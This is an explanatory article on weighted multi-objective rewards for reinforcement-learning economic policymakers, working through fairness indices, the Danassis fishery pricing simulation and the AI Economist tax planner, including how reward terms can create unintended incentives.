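# Weighted rewards for learned economic policies: trading off welfare, resource stocks and fairness

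## What a weighted reward is and how fairness is put into a number

A weighted reward is a single number that combines several goals. To calculate it, researchers score each goal, multiply each score by a factor called its weight, and add the results. They use weighted rewards to train programs that make economic policy in simulation, such as setting prices, writing tax schedules or sharing out a resource. The goals have to be combined because the usual training method, reinforcement learning, trains a program to increase one number, while a public authority nearly always cares about more than one thing.

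A fishing regulator might train a program to set the price of each species every month. Higher prices raise fishers' incomes but leave buyers worse off. Prices also affect how hard the boats work, and so how many fish remain next year. Prices that suit the cod boats may leave the herring boats with very little. The regulator therefore has to train one program to balance four concerns: fishers' income, buyers' welfare, the fish stock and fair shares. This example resembles the simulated fishery market that Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues built to test learned prices in *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets* (2021).

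### How a program learns a policy

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes something about its surroundings, such as the fish stocks and the buyers' budgets. It then takes an action, here setting prices, and receives a number called the reward. The program's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions with good consequences become more likely.

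"Good consequences" means more than the reward of the next step. Training aims at the return, which Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, defines as the discounted sum of all the rewards still to come:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the value in the fishery simulation, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward today. With γ = 0.9, it would count for almost nothing. A program with a low discount factor therefore gains little from sparing fish for later income, whatever weights are chosen.

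Because people react to economic policies, many researchers use a two-level setting in which the policymaker (or planner) trains alongside agents that are also learning. The policymaker is the learning system that sets the prices or taxes. In the fishery, it posts prices and the fishers choose how much effort to put in. After they catch and sell their fish, each fisher receives their revenue as a reward, and the policymaker receives its weighted sum. Both sides then update their policies and repeat the process.

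When the policymaker and the fishers learn together, the policymaker encounters the fishers' adaptations during training, including the awkward ones. But training is also unstable, which Rawat attributes to each side's learning problem changing whenever the other side's policy does. The rules keep changing for the fishers, and a price that worked on inexperienced fishers may fail once they become skilled. A simpler design avoids this instability by letting only the policymaker learn while the rest of the economy follows a fixed model, but it depends on the model's assumptions about how people respond being right.

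The person who writes the reward is a different party from the policymaker, and "designer" is the better word for that role.

### The weighted sum

In its simplest form the designer's formula looks like this:

reward = w₁ × welfare + w₂ × stock penalty + w₃ × fairness

The welfare term measures what the agents get out of the economy, such as income, revenue, or utility (a number for how much someone values what they receive). Designers can split this term into parts with their own weights. Danassis and colleagues weight the fishers' average revenue and the buyers' average utility separately, since the two tend to push prices in opposite directions.

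The stock penalty is zero when the resource is at or above a reference level and negative below it. With several species, the designer must also decide how to combine their shortfalls. The fishery simulation bases the penalty on the species with the largest shortfall, so a healthy herring stock cannot make up for a collapsing cod stock.

The fairness term is an index that takes everyone's individual share and returns one number for how equal the shares are.

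### Why the fish stock needs a term of its own

A fish stock renews itself, at a pace that depends on how many fish are left. In the model that Danassis and colleagues adopt from fisheries economics, if x fish remain after the harvest, the stock at the next step is

F(x) = x · e^(g·(1 − x/S))

where S is the level at which an unfished stock settles and g is the growth rate. Their simulations set g = 1, and a few values show how the rule behaves. If the boats leave the full stock alone, it stays at S. If they leave half of S, the stock climbs back to 82% of S, so nature has added 32% of S. If they leave a tenth, it climbs only to 25%. The depleted stock has more than doubled, but it has added just 15% of S, less than half as many new fish as before. The largest catch that the boats can repeat forever is about a third of S per step, and they get it by leaving roughly 43% of S in the water each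 time.

Manuel Barange of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) put the same idea in banking terms to UN News (2025): "we are extracting more than the interest the bank gives us." The FAO's 2026 report, according to MSC (2026), the fishery certification body, classes 62.4% of the world's fish stocks as biologically sustainable, against 64.5% two years earlier. (The newer report covers more stocks with a new method, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.)

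Suppose eight equally skilled fishers share a stock, and one of them lands an extra tonne. That fisher keeps all the money. The missing tonne means less regrowth and smaller catches later, but all eight share that loss, so the one who caused it bears only about an eighth. The extra tonne is therefore profitable for that fisher even when it costs the group several times what it earns. The other seven have the same incentive, so together they can run down the stock they live on. Economists call a cost that falls on others and is not reflected in the price an externality, and they call this particular problem the tragedy of the commons.

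A policymaker that maximises everyone's welfare already has some reason to protect the stock, because fish sold today cannot breed and add to future sales. The strength of that reason depends on the discount factor and the length of each simulated episode. The stock penalty adds a reason that does not depend on future sales.

The reference level deserves as much attention as the weight. The fishery simulation uses the unfished level, S, so the penalty never reaches zero while anyone is fishing. Under the simulation's growth rule, even the largest sustainable catch leaves the stock about 24% below S when the boats next go out. The FAO counts a stock as overfished only when its biomass falls below 80% of the level that supports the maximum sustainable yield, as Down To Earth's *UNOC3* explains. A penalty with that reference level would not affect moderate fishing and would apply only when the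 stock was seriously depleted.

### Three indices of fairness

Any fairness index requires a decision about what people should have equal amounts of. *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation* (Jain, Chiu and Hawe, 1984) separates this decision from the choice of formula. Jain, Chiu and Hawe worked on computer networks, where some of their colleagues wanted equal delay for all users and others wanted equal throughput. Their formula works on whichever quantity the designer picks. If people have unequal claims, the designer first divides each person's amount by what that person is entitled to, so a customer who pays double and receives double counts as fairly treated.

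The three indices below are applied here to income. For example, four fishers earn 10, 20, 30 and 40 thousand dollars a year, for a total of 100 thousand and a mean of 25 thousand. N is the number of people, and x₁ to x_N are their incomes.

The Jain index divides the square of the total by N times the sum of the squares:

J = (x₁ + … + x_N)² / (N · (x₁² + … + x_N²))

For the four fishers this gives 100² / (4 × 3,000) = 0.83. The index equals 1 when everyone has the same amount and 1/N when one of N people has everything. Jain and colleagues give an example with 20 dollars and 100 people. If ten people get 2 dollars each and the other ninety get nothing, the index is 0.10. In general, when some people share the money equally and the rest get nothing, the index equals the fraction of people who get a share. Jain and colleagues also wanted a number that did not depend on the unit of measurement.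 The variance does depend on it, since payments of 1, 3 and 5 dollars have a variance of 4, while the same payments in cents have a variance of 40,000.

The Gini coefficient is the one that turns up in newspapers. It adds up the income gaps between all pairs of people and scales the result:

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all ordered pairs) / (2 · N · (x₁ + … + x_N))

The income gaps between the four fishers are 10, 20, 30, 10, 20 and 10. They add up to 100, or 200 when each pair is counted in both directions, so G = 200 / (2 × 4 × 100) = 0.25. If all four incomes were equal, G would be 0.

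The Gini index is usually dated to 1912. Ceriani and Verme (2012), in *The origins of the Gini index*, find 13 formulations of it in *Variabilità e Mutabilità*, the book that the Italian statistician Corrado Gini published that year. Pellegrino (2024), in *The Gini coefficient*, dates the average difference between pairs to 1912 and Gini's "concentration ratio" to 1914, and credits the exact formula in use today to another Italian, Gaetano Pietra, in 1915. Gini's ratio ran from 0 to 1, whereas today's formula runs from 0 to (N − 1)/N, so if one of the four fishers took everything, G would be 0.75. The difference is negligible in a national population, but it matters in simulations, which often have fewer than a dozen agents.

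Anthony Atkinson, a British economist, started from a different place in 1970. He imagined a judge who looks at a distribution of incomes and asks: what income, if everyone had it, would be just as good as this? Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, calls this the equally distributed equivalent income. The index is the proportion by which it falls short of the mean:

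A = 1 − M / mean, with M = ((x₁^(1−ε) + … + x_N^(1−ε)) / N)^(1/(1−ε))

The parameter ε (epsilon) expresses how much the judge dislikes inequality. At ε = 1 the formula for M breaks down, and the geometric mean (x₁ · … · x_N)^(1/N) takes its place. For the four fishers the geometric mean is about 22.1, so A = 1 − 22.1/25 = 0.115. A judge with ε = 1 would accept a total income 11.5% smaller if everyone got the same. The index is 0 under equality and cannot exceed 1. (Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas in 1969, as Atkinson learned only once a journal had accepted his paper, according to the collective tribute Aaberge (2017).)

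Atkinson offered a thought experiment to help choose ε. Someone takes a dollar from a richer person and carries it to a poorer one in a leaky bucket, and a judge decides how much can leak out before the transfer is pointless. In Creedy's example, the richer person has twice the income of the poorer. At ε = 1 the judge tolerates a leak of 50 cents, and at ε = 0.2 only 13 cents. The fishery simulation uses ε = 1.

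The Jain index rises as shares become more equal, while the Gini (G) and Atkinson (A) indices fall, because they measure inequality. Adding a raw Gini coefficient to the reward with a positive weight therefore rewards the policymaker for increasing inequality, so designers usually use 1 − G or 1 − A instead.

| Index | Range | Value under equality | Four fishers | Form that enters the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
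| Jain | 1/N to 1 | 1 | 0.83 | J = 0.83 |
| Gini | 0 to (N − 1)/N | 0 | 0.25 | 1 − G = 0.75 |
| Atkinson (ε = 1) | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.115 | 1 − A = 0.885 |

Authors do not always say when they have subtracted an inequality index from 1 so that higher values mean more equality. *A Mood Value for Fair Resource Allocations* (2017) openly lists "1-Atkinson" next to the Jain index. Danassis and colleagues define the Gini coefficient in the usual way, with 0 as perfect equality, but report a value of 0.94 for their eight fishers. A raw Gini coefficient for eight people cannot exceed 0.875, so the figure must be 1 − G, which indicates a very equal fishery.

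Subtracting G from the reward is often equivalent to adding 1 − G, since the two versions differ only by a constant at every step. But some simulations, including the fishery, end an episode early if a stock collapses. In those simulations, the constant adds a small reward for each step that the stock survives, so the choice of version can change which policy scores best.

### Adding up, and the Pareto frontier

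Suppose a designer has trained three policies for the fishery and written down their average scores. The numbers here are invented.

| Policy | Welfare | Stock penalty | Fairness | Reward with all weights 1 | Reward with welfare weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 2.50 |
| B | 0.55 | −0.15 | 0.85 | 1.25 | 2.35 |
| C | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

B scores higher with equal weights, but A scores higher when the weight on welfare is tripled. The fish and the fishers are the same in the last two columns, and only the rate at which the formula trades one goal for another differs. A weighted sum keeps that rate constant. With equal weights, a 0.1 gain in welfare offsets a 0.1 larger stock penalty, whether the stock is nearly full or nearly gone. Turning several objectives into one number is called scalarisation. The weighted sum is its linear form, and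 other forms let the rate vary.

In practice, designers tend to choose the numbers by trial and error. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe this process for a reservoir with a power plant. The designer sets a large penalty for a flood, a reward for power output and a penalty for each step in which farmers are short of water. The designer then trains the program and changes the numbers if its behaviour is unsatisfactory.

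Policy C loses in both columns, and it would lose under any positive weights, because B beats it on all three goals. One policy dominates another when it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto set, and their scores form the Pareto frontier, where no goal can improve without another getting worse. If A, B and C were the only policies available, A and B would form the Pareto set.

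A designer can also keep the scores separate and look for the frontier itself, instead of combining them in a weighted sum. Rawat describes this version of the problem, in which the reward is a list of numbers and the solution is a set of undominated policies instead of a single best one. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the Pareto set always contains the best policy for any scoring rule that rises with every objective, such as a sum with positive weights. So if training finds the maximum of such a sum, the resulting policy is on the frontier, and the weights determine where.

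## A price-setting policy for a simulated fishery

Danassis and colleagues built a simulated fishery to test whether learned prices could protect fish stocks that an ordinary market would deplete. At every time step, their policymaker sets a price for each of four species, and eight fishers, who are also learning, decide how hard to fish for each one. The researchers released the paper in 2021, revised it in January 2023, and presented a short version that May at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems. The policymaker's reward is a weighted sum of four terms. They trained it with equal weights and then with each term alone, to show what each term does without the others.

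### How the boats catch fish

An episode lasts up to 500 steps and starts with every stock at its unfished level, S. At each step, a fisher chooses an effort between 0 and 1 for each species. The model multiplies that effort by the fisher's skill, which is 1 for a speciality and 0.5 for everything else. The total catch of a species is then

H = E · s / (2S)

where E is the fishers' combined effort after the adjustment for skill, and s is the current stock. (The catch can never exceed s.) The fishers share the catch in proportion to their adjusted efforts. The fish that escape then breed according to the growth rule F, so the next stock is F(s − H).

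Under this formula, if the stock halves, the same effort brings in half as many fish. Danassis and colleagues set the cost of fishing to zero, so a fisher earns the price times the catch for each species and never loses money at a positive price. The simulation therefore leaves out a real crew's decision to stay in port when fuel costs more than the fish will fetch.

The researchers ran a plentiful fishery, with S at about 5.1 units for each species, and a scarce one, with S at about 2.8. Under the model's equations, if everyone fished at full effort, the boats would take a little under half of each stock per step in the plentiful fishery and roughly four fifths or more in the scarce one. A nearly empty stock multiplies by at most e, about 2.7, in one step, so it can survive any steady harvest of less than 63% per step. Fishing at full effort can therefore wipe out a species in the scarce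 fishery but not in the plentiful one.

### The market that the policymaker has to beat

Eight buyers arrive at each step, each representing a class of similar customers. Each has a budget and a valuation for every species, all drawn at random between 0 and 1. A buyer's utility is the sum, over the four species, of the amount received times the buyer's valuation of that species. The buyers do not learn, and a new set replaces them at the next step.

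Danassis and colleagues use market equilibrium prices as the benchmark. At these prices, all the fish sell and every buyer spends their whole budget on the species that offer them the most value for money. The researchers calculate the prices at each step and let the fishers learn under them, without a policymaker.

Because the buyers always spend everything, the fishers' combined revenue in this market does not depend on how much they catch. If the buyers bring 4,000 dollars and the boats land two tonnes of a single species, the price is 2,000 dollars a tonne. If the boats land only one tonne, the price is 4,000 dollars and the group earns the same total. The fishers could all halve their effort and lose no revenue. But a fisher who cuts back alone loses part of their revenue to the other seven, so each has a reason to keep fishing hard.

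The buyers' total budget also caps the fishers' revenue, which is one of the four objectives. At equilibrium prices the fishers already receive that entire budget, so the most a policymaker can do for them in the short run is match the market.

The workshop version of the paper also contains a proof that equilibrium prices can destroy a fishery even if a single owner runs it and plans ahead perfectly. In the 60-month example that Danassis and colleagues work through, the proof requires the buyers' total budget in the first month to be at least 47.5 times the budget in any later month. They consider this plausible because the number of buyers might fall over time. However, a similar condition has to hold in each later month (46.7 times in the second month, and so on), and these factors multiply. Over the five years, the buyers' money would have to shrink by a factor more than 70 digits long.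 No real market shrinks that much, so the case for intervening rests on the simulations.

### The reward, term by term

At each step the policymaker receives

reward = w_h · (1/N) · Σ u_n + w_b · (1/B) · Σ u_b + w_s · min_r [min(s_r − S_r, 0)] + w_f · Fair(x)

The first two terms measure welfare. The first is the fishers' average revenue, where N is the number of fishers and u_n is the revenue of fisher n. The second is the buyers' average utility, where B is the number of buyers and u_b is the utility of buyer b.

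The third is the stock penalty, where s_r is the current stock of species r and S_r is its unfished level. The inner minimum gives each species' shortfall as a negative number, and the outer minimum picks the largest shortfall.

The last term is a fairness index. The main results use the Jain index, but Danassis and colleagues obtained similar results with the Gini and Atkinson indices. The four weights w_h, w_b, w_s and w_f each lie between 0 and 1.

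The paper earlier defines x as the table of how much of each species each buyer receives. By that notation, the fairness term covers the buyers but not the fishers, even though the researchers report fairness scores for both groups. A regulator worried about the owners of small boats could give "fairness" a large weight in this formula and end up rewarding equal shares among the buyers.

The policymaker observes the fishers' efforts, the four stocks, and the buyers' budgets and valuations, then sets the prices. A separate program then allocates the fish to maximise the buyers' total utility within their budgets. Unlike equilibrium prices, learned prices can leave some fish unsold and some money unspent. The policymaker and the fishers each have their own small neural network and learn with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that limits how much a policy can change in one update.

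Since fishing is free, a low price cannot make the fishers lose money. But the policymaker sees the fishing efforts before it sets prices, so it could learn to lower the price of a species whenever the boats fish it too heavily. The fishers would then learn by trial and error that they earn more by fishing less.

### What the learned prices did

The table shows results from the plentiful fishery as changes from the outcome at market equilibrium prices. Danassis and colleagues averaged each figure over the last 400 episodes of eight training runs. A negative change in the stock shortfall is an improvement.

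| Change from the market outcome | Equal weights | Fishers' revenue only | Buyers' utility only | Stock only | Fairness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishers' welfare | −7.4% | −1.7% | −72.9% | −31.4% | −34.1% |
| Buyers' welfare | −7.0% | −24.7% | +15.4% | +1.2% | +2.9% |
| Stock shortfall | −15.3% | −2.6% | −10.6% | −21.8% | −13.0% |
| Jain index, fishers | −0.61% | −0.05% | −0.64% | −0.72% | −0.14% |
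| Jain index, buyers | −0.12% | −0.18% | −0.05% | −0.09% | −0.07% |

With equal weights, fishers and buyers each lose about 7% of their welfare, while the average shortfall of the worst-off stock narrows from 34% of the unfished level to 28.5%. Buyers leave 6% of their budgets unspent, which accounts for most of the fishers' loss. Leftover money has no value to buyers in this model, so they do not gain what the fishers lose. About 14% of the catch also goes unsold. The policymaker had to search for market-clearing prices by trial and error, and it found prices that nearly clear the market.

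When the reward counts only the fishers' revenue, the fishers come within 2% of the ceiling, but the buyers lose a quarter of their utility. This is probably because buyers can still spend all their money when prices are above equilibrium. They get less fish for it, the rest goes unsold, and the reward does not account for the waste.

When the reward counts only the buyers' welfare, the fishers lose 73% of their revenue. At low prices the buyers' budgets hardly restrict them, so the fish can go to whoever values it most, even if they have little money. That is how this policymaker could beat the market by 15% for buyers. In a real fishery, most boats would stop going out long before revenue fell that far, and the buyers would get very little fish. The simulated fishers keep fishing because they have no costs and no other job available.

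The stock-only and fairness-only policymakers each reduce the fishers' revenue by about a third and leave the buyers slightly better off. Neither reward includes revenue, so training did not push the policymakers to preserve it. Danassis and colleagues present these single-objective versions as extreme cases and leave the choice of intermediate weights to the designer.

### Why the fairness scores barely moved

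All the versions score at least 0.98 on the Jain index, including the one that takes away 73% of the fishers' revenue. The index depends only on how income is divided, so it doesn't change if all eight fishers lose three quarters of their income.

The fairness-only policymaker's result is more surprising, because it scored below the market on fairness for both groups even though fairness was its only objective. It also scored below the revenue-only policymaker on fairness among fishers and below the buyers-only policymaker on fairness among buyers. The differences are tiny, which suggests that the policymaker had almost nothing to improve.

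The fishers have nearly the same skills and the same maximum effort, so they earn nearly the same amount if they all exert equal effort. Even if the policymaker set three of the four prices to zero, favouring specialists in the fourth species, equal effort would give a Jain index of about 0.9.

The buyers' reported score of 0.98, by contrast, almost certainly comes from adding up what each of the eight buyer slots received over many steps, which evens out good and bad draws. The buyers' budgets are random numbers between 0 and 1, and a set of such budgets typically has a Jain index of only about 0.75, so shares that roughly followed the budgets at a single step would score about the same. A score calculated from these totals would stay high even if the buyers received very unequal shares at every step.

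So this fishery gives little evidence about what a fairness term does. A proper test would need fishers who differ in ways that matter, such as a few large trawlers among many small boats, and an index that includes their incomes.

### When fish are scarce

The learned prices made a much larger difference in the scarce fishery, where full effort leads to collapse. Danassis and colleagues reported at AAMAS that the worst-off stock was on average 97.3% below its unfished level at market equilibrium prices, 82.1% below with equal weights, and 63.3% below with the stock-only reward. The equal-weights policymaker therefore kept more than six times as many fish in that stock as the market did, and the stock-only policymaker kept nearly fourteen times as many.

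Collapses also became rarer. The fishers permanently depleted the resource in 9.79% of episodes with market prices, 4.59% with equal weights and 2.24% with the stock-only reward. The earliest collapse came at step 48 with market prices, step 180 with equal weights and step 258 with the stock-only reward.

This is the paper's best evidence for learned prices, but the rescue was only partial, since a stock 82% below its unfished level is in very poor shape by any fisheries standard. The reward weighted the stock term equally with three others, so a designer who wanted a healthier stock would have to raise w_s or change the term it multiplies.

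### What the stock penalty punishes

Since the penalty starts at the unfished level, the policymaker pays it even at the harvest-maximising stock, which is about 24% lower.

That 24% assumes a constant price, a growth rate of 1 and almost no discounting, so that the fishers earn the most over time by taking the largest catch they can repeat forever. At that point one more fish left in the water adds exactly one fish to the next stock. If x is the stock left after the harvest, this means

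(1 − x/S) · e^(1 − x/S) = 1

The solution is x = 0.43 S, which grows back to 0.76 S before the next harvest. With the simulation's discount factor of 0.99 the answer is still 24%. (This figure is a calculation from the model's equations, not a result that Danassis and colleagues report.)

The same equations can convert the simulation results into catches. The next table does this by treating each average stock as constant, which is a simplification. It also shows how much of the shortfall would remain against two other reference levels, the harvest-maximising stock and the FAO's threshold for an overfished stock. That threshold is 80% of the harvest-maximising stock, or about 39% below the unfished level in this model.

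| Fishery and prices | Below the unfished level | Repeatable catch, as a share of the maximum | Below the harvest-maximising stock (% of S) | Below the FAO line (% of S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful, market | 34% | 96% | 10 | 0 |
| Plentiful, equal weights | 28.5% | 99% | 5 | 0 |
| Plentiful, stock only | 26% | nearly 100% | 2 | 0 |
| Scarce, market | 97.3% | 5% | 74 | 58 |
| Scarce, equal weights | 82.1% | 33% | 58 | 43 |
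| Scarce, stock only | 63.3% | 63% | 40 | 24 |

On these numbers, the plentiful fishery was hardly in trouble. At market prices it could sustain 96% of the largest possible catch, and its average stock would not count as overfished by the FAO's definition. The equal-weights policymaker gave up 7% of welfare on each side to fix a shortfall of about 3% of the catch. If the penalty had started at the FAO's threshold for overfishing, the third term would have stayed close to zero, and the policymaker could have concentrated on clearing the market. The same penalty would still have been large in the scarce fishery.

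A penalty based on the unfished level also keeps rewarding the policymaker for limiting fishing after the stock has reached its most productive size. The repeatable catch would be 88% of the maximum with the stock 10% below the unfished level, 72% at 5% below, and zero at the unfished level. No policymaker in these simulations raised the stock that far. Even the stock-only version stopped slightly short of the harvest-maximising stock, because prices only weakly limit fishing when fishing costs nothing. But for a policymaker that could set quotas, the best response to the third term alone would be to ban fishing.

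A designer might want more fish in the sea than the largest catch requires, because other animals eat them and a larger stock protects against bad years. Those aims could justify deliberately choosing the unfished level, but the model includes neither predators nor bad years.

The penalty is linear, so a fall in a species' stock from 100% to 90% of its unfished level reduces the policymaker's reward as much as a fall from 15% to 5%, even though the first is harmless and the second brings the species close to collapse. Squaring the shortfall would be one way to make the penalty steeper when stocks are low.

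### Ending the episode at collapse

Danassis and colleagues end an episode when the resource is depleted. This is a natural choice, since there is nothing left to catch, but it changes what the policymaker gains from keeping fish alive.

Suppose the policymaker receives a reward of 1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, surviving all 500 steps gives a return of about 99. An episode that ends at step 48, like the shortest one under market prices, gives a return of about 38, which is more than 60% lower. Even without a stock penalty, the policymaker would therefore have a strong reason to avoid an early collapse. A collapse at step 258 lowers the return by only about 7%, because the later rewards are heavily discounted.

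The fairness term probably adds to this effect. If the index stays near 1 whatever the policymaker does, w_f is in practice a fixed reward for each step the fishery survives. Someone who raised w_f in the scarce fishery might see the stocks improve and conclude that fair prices help the stocks, when the policymaker had only learned to make the episodes last longer.

The stock-only policymaker has the opposite incentive. Its reward is never positive, and collapse ends the penalties, so the formula favours depleting the stock quickly unless the designer adds a penalty for collapse. With the scarce fishery's average shortfall of 63.3% of S, the discounted rewards over 500 steps total about −63. If the stock had been at zero from the start and the episode had ended at step 48, the total would have been about −38, which is a better score.

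The trained policymaker did not do this, and it had the fewest collapses of the three. One likely reason is that it does not steer the boats. The fishers earn money only while there are fish, so their own learning favours avoiding collapse. Relying on this would be risky if the policymaker had more direct control. A designer can remove the problem by continuing the episode to step 500 after a collapse and applying the full penalty at every remaining step.

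With equal weights, the relative sizes of the four terms determine whether their sum is positive, and therefore whether a collapse helps or hurts the score. This does not affect the plentiful fishery, where the boats cannot catch enough to end an episode.

### A penalty for moving prices

Learned prices are of little use to a regulator if they are far from what the market would accept. Danassis and colleagues suggest that a government could tax or subsidise the difference between the learned and equilibrium prices, or buy and sell from reserves. The cost of either depends on the size of the difference. With equal weights, the learned prices averaged 170% to 437% above the equilibrium prices, depending on the species.

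Those averages probably overstate the typical gap. At equilibrium prices, the buyers can just afford the whole catch. If every price were 170% higher, they could afford only about 37% of it, yet they bought about 86%. An average of percentage differences can become very large if the equilibrium price is occasionally close to zero, which may have happened here.

To bring the prices closer together, the researchers added a fifth term to the reward:

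− w_i · |p − p_ME|

where p is the policymaker's price, p_ME is the equilibrium price and w_i is the new weight. With all the weights at 1, the average difference fell to between 17% and 20%. About 19% of the individual prices were within 5% of equilibrium, another 45% were within 20%, and the remaining 36% were further away.

The extra term works against the stock penalty. The policymaker can only set prices, and the market price does not account for damage to future catches. Rewarding the policymaker for staying near that price therefore discourages the correction that the stock penalty is meant to encourage.

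A designer would have to check how much of the benefit to the stock remains at each value of w_i. A smaller w_i might allow a moderate change in price and keep more of the benefit. The scarce fishery would be the most informative case to check, because its sea was partly stocked under the learned prices and nearly empty without them.

The researchers also note that a real regulator would not know the equilibrium prices in advance and could use the current market price as the reference. This could be a weaker restriction. If the reference is last month's actual price, including the effect of earlier interventions, the penalty limits how fast prices move but not how far. The policymaker could then raise or lower a price a long way over a year or two in small steps.

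### Noisy information and the limits of the evidence

Buyers' valuations are private, and buyers may not know their own precisely. Danassis and colleagues therefore trained equal-weights policymakers on imprecise information. In one test, they sorted the valuations into ten bins and showed the policymaker only the midpoint of each bin. In others, they added random noise of up to 10% to the fishers' efforts, or to both the efforts and the valuations.

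| Change from the market outcome | Exact information | Valuations in ten bins | Noisy efforts | Noisy efforts and valuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishers' welfare | −7.4% | −9.7% | −7.1% | −9.2% |
| Buyers' welfare | −7.0% | −11.5% | −5.2% | −10.0% |
| Stock shortfall | −15.3% | −21.7% | −19.6% | −24.6% |

Welfare fell by a few points at most, and it rose slightly when only the efforts were noisy. The welfare results support the researchers' conclusion that the policymaker is robust, but the stock results are odder. The policymaker with binned valuations reduced the shortfall by 21.7%, practically the same as the 21.8% that the stock-only policymaker achieved with exact information, even though it had less information and its reward included three other terms. If training had found the best policy for each reward, the stock-only policymaker should have done clearly better.

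Training may settle on policies somewhat short of the best. Blurred valuations might also make the policymaker worse at clearing the market, which would incidentally reduce the fishers' catch. In either case, something other than the weights can produce differences of five or six points in the stock row, and the difference between equal weights and stock only is that size.

The value of an observation can also depend on the objective. The Quantitative Fisheries Center's *Reinforcement Learning Informs Harvest Control Rule Design*, a briefing on a 2025 study, describes policies that decide how much to harvest from fish populations whose breeding success varies greatly. Knowing the average weight of the fish helped when the manager wanted trophy fish for anglers, but not when the aim was the largest yield or a steadier yield for a manager who dislikes risk. Similarly, a regulator who mainly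 cares about the stock could perhaps do without private valuations, while one who cares about buyers may need them more.

Danassis and colleagues ran each configuration eight times and report that every improvement over the market was statistically significant at the 5% level. These tests compare each policymaker with the market, so they do not show whether two policymakers differ. The researchers also found similar results in a larger fishery with 12 fishers, 12 buyer classes and six species.

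The main experiments cover only five settings of the weights, one with all of them equal and four with a single term. These show that dropping a term can greatly harm the people it represented. They do not show whether outcomes change gradually or suddenly as a weight moves from 0 to 1, and a regulator would mostly be choosing among those intermediate values. For instance, doubling w_s might have brought the scarce stock most of the way to the stock-only result with little loss of revenue, or the fishers might have lost nearly a third of their income first.

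The model also simplifies how people behave. Fishers never leave the industry, and buyers never return to buy again or save their money for a lower price. The policymaker observes the exact size of every fish stock, which real fisheries scientists can only estimate from surveys and catch records.

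## The AI Economist: multiplying equality by productivity

The fishers in Danassis and colleagues' simulation were too alike for a fairness term to matter much. The AI Economist, a system for learning income taxes from researchers at Salesforce and Harvard, is a better test of one because its best-paid worker earns about twice as much per house as its worst-paid. Its reward also has a different form, multiplying a fairness score by total income, so it contains no weights. Zheng, Trott and colleagues introduced the system in *The AI Economist* (2020) and tested it in more settings and with a second objective in *The AI Economist* (2022).

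### An economy of gatherers and builders

In the main version, four workers move around a 25-by-25 grid and collect wood and stone. A worker can build a house from one unit of each, and the payment depends on the worker's skill. In the 2020 experiments, the four workers received 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 and 22.2 coins per house. Workers can also sell wood and stone to each other on an open market.

Every action costs some labour. A worker's utility is

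u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η) − L

where C is the worker's coins after tax, L is the labour done so far, and η (eta) is a positive number that makes each extra coin worth less than the one before.

Without taxes, the workers in Zheng and colleagues' 2020 simulation specialize. The two least skilled stop building and sell materials, while the most skilled buys materials and builds. These roles follow from the pay rather than from explicit programming, and they leave the workers with very unequal incomes.

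An episode lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate between 0 and 100% for each of the seven US federal income tax brackets, with one coin standing for 1,000 dollars. All workers face the same rates and share the revenue equally at the end of the year. The planner observes what the workers own and earn but not how skilled they are. Higher tax rates also tend to make people work less, which is the usual difficulty with income taxes.

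### Training workers and planner together

Joint training can fail here because untrained workers soon learn to do nothing. They wander about and earn hardly anything, while the labour of each move lowers their score, so they score better by staying idle. High random taxes make this worse. Once the workers are idle, the planner cannot learn how taxes affect work.

Zheng and colleagues therefore introduce the difficulties in stages, a method called curriculum learning. In the 2022 version, the workers first train for 50 million steps without taxes, while the penalty for labour gradually rises to its full level. They then train for another billion steps with taxes, while the highest rate the planner may set gradually rises.

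The researchers also use entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for random behaviour to the training objective. A large bonus at first keeps the planner's taxes close to random, so the workers learn to cope with many different tax schedules. The bonus then shrinks, and at roughly 30 million steps the planner starts to improve its taxes. When the researchers shrank the bonus too quickly, the planner failed to improve. This bonus also has a weight, but it is used only to aid training and doesn't reflect a judgement about what makes a good economy.

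### The two objectives

The first objective is equality times productivity:

equality = 1 − G · N/(N − 1)

productivity = C₁ + … + C_N

social welfare = equality × productivity

G is the Gini coefficient of the workers' coins. The factor N/(N − 1) scales it so that equality is exactly 0 when one worker owns everything, however small the group. For the four fishers who earned 10, 20, 30 and 40, G is 0.25 and the scaled value is 0.333. Equality is therefore 0.667, and multiplying it by the total earnings of 100 gives 66.7.

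The second objective is a weighted sum of the workers' utilities:

social welfare = ω₁·u₁ + … + ω_N·u_N, with each ω proportional to 1/C and all of them adding up to 1

At incomes of 10, 20, 30 and 40, the weights are 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. Zheng and colleagues call this objective utilitarian, although a plain utilitarian sum would give everyone the same weight. Unlike the product of equality and productivity, their objective treats labour as lowering workers' welfare.

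With either objective, the planner's reward at each step is the change in social welfare since the previous step. The planner earns nothing when social welfare stays the same, whereas the fishery's policymaker collected fairness points at every step. Without discounting, the rewards would add up to the social welfare at the end of the episode, but with the 2022 discount factor of 0.998, a gain at the last step counts about 13.5% as much as the same gain at the start, so training somewhat favours early gains.

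### How the learned taxes compared

Zheng and colleagues compare the planner with three alternatives. The free market has no taxes. The US federal schedule has rates that climb from 10% to 37%. The strongest alternative in most comparisons is a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It sets the tax rate at income z to

τ(z) = (1 − W(z)) / (1 − W(z) + α(z) · e)

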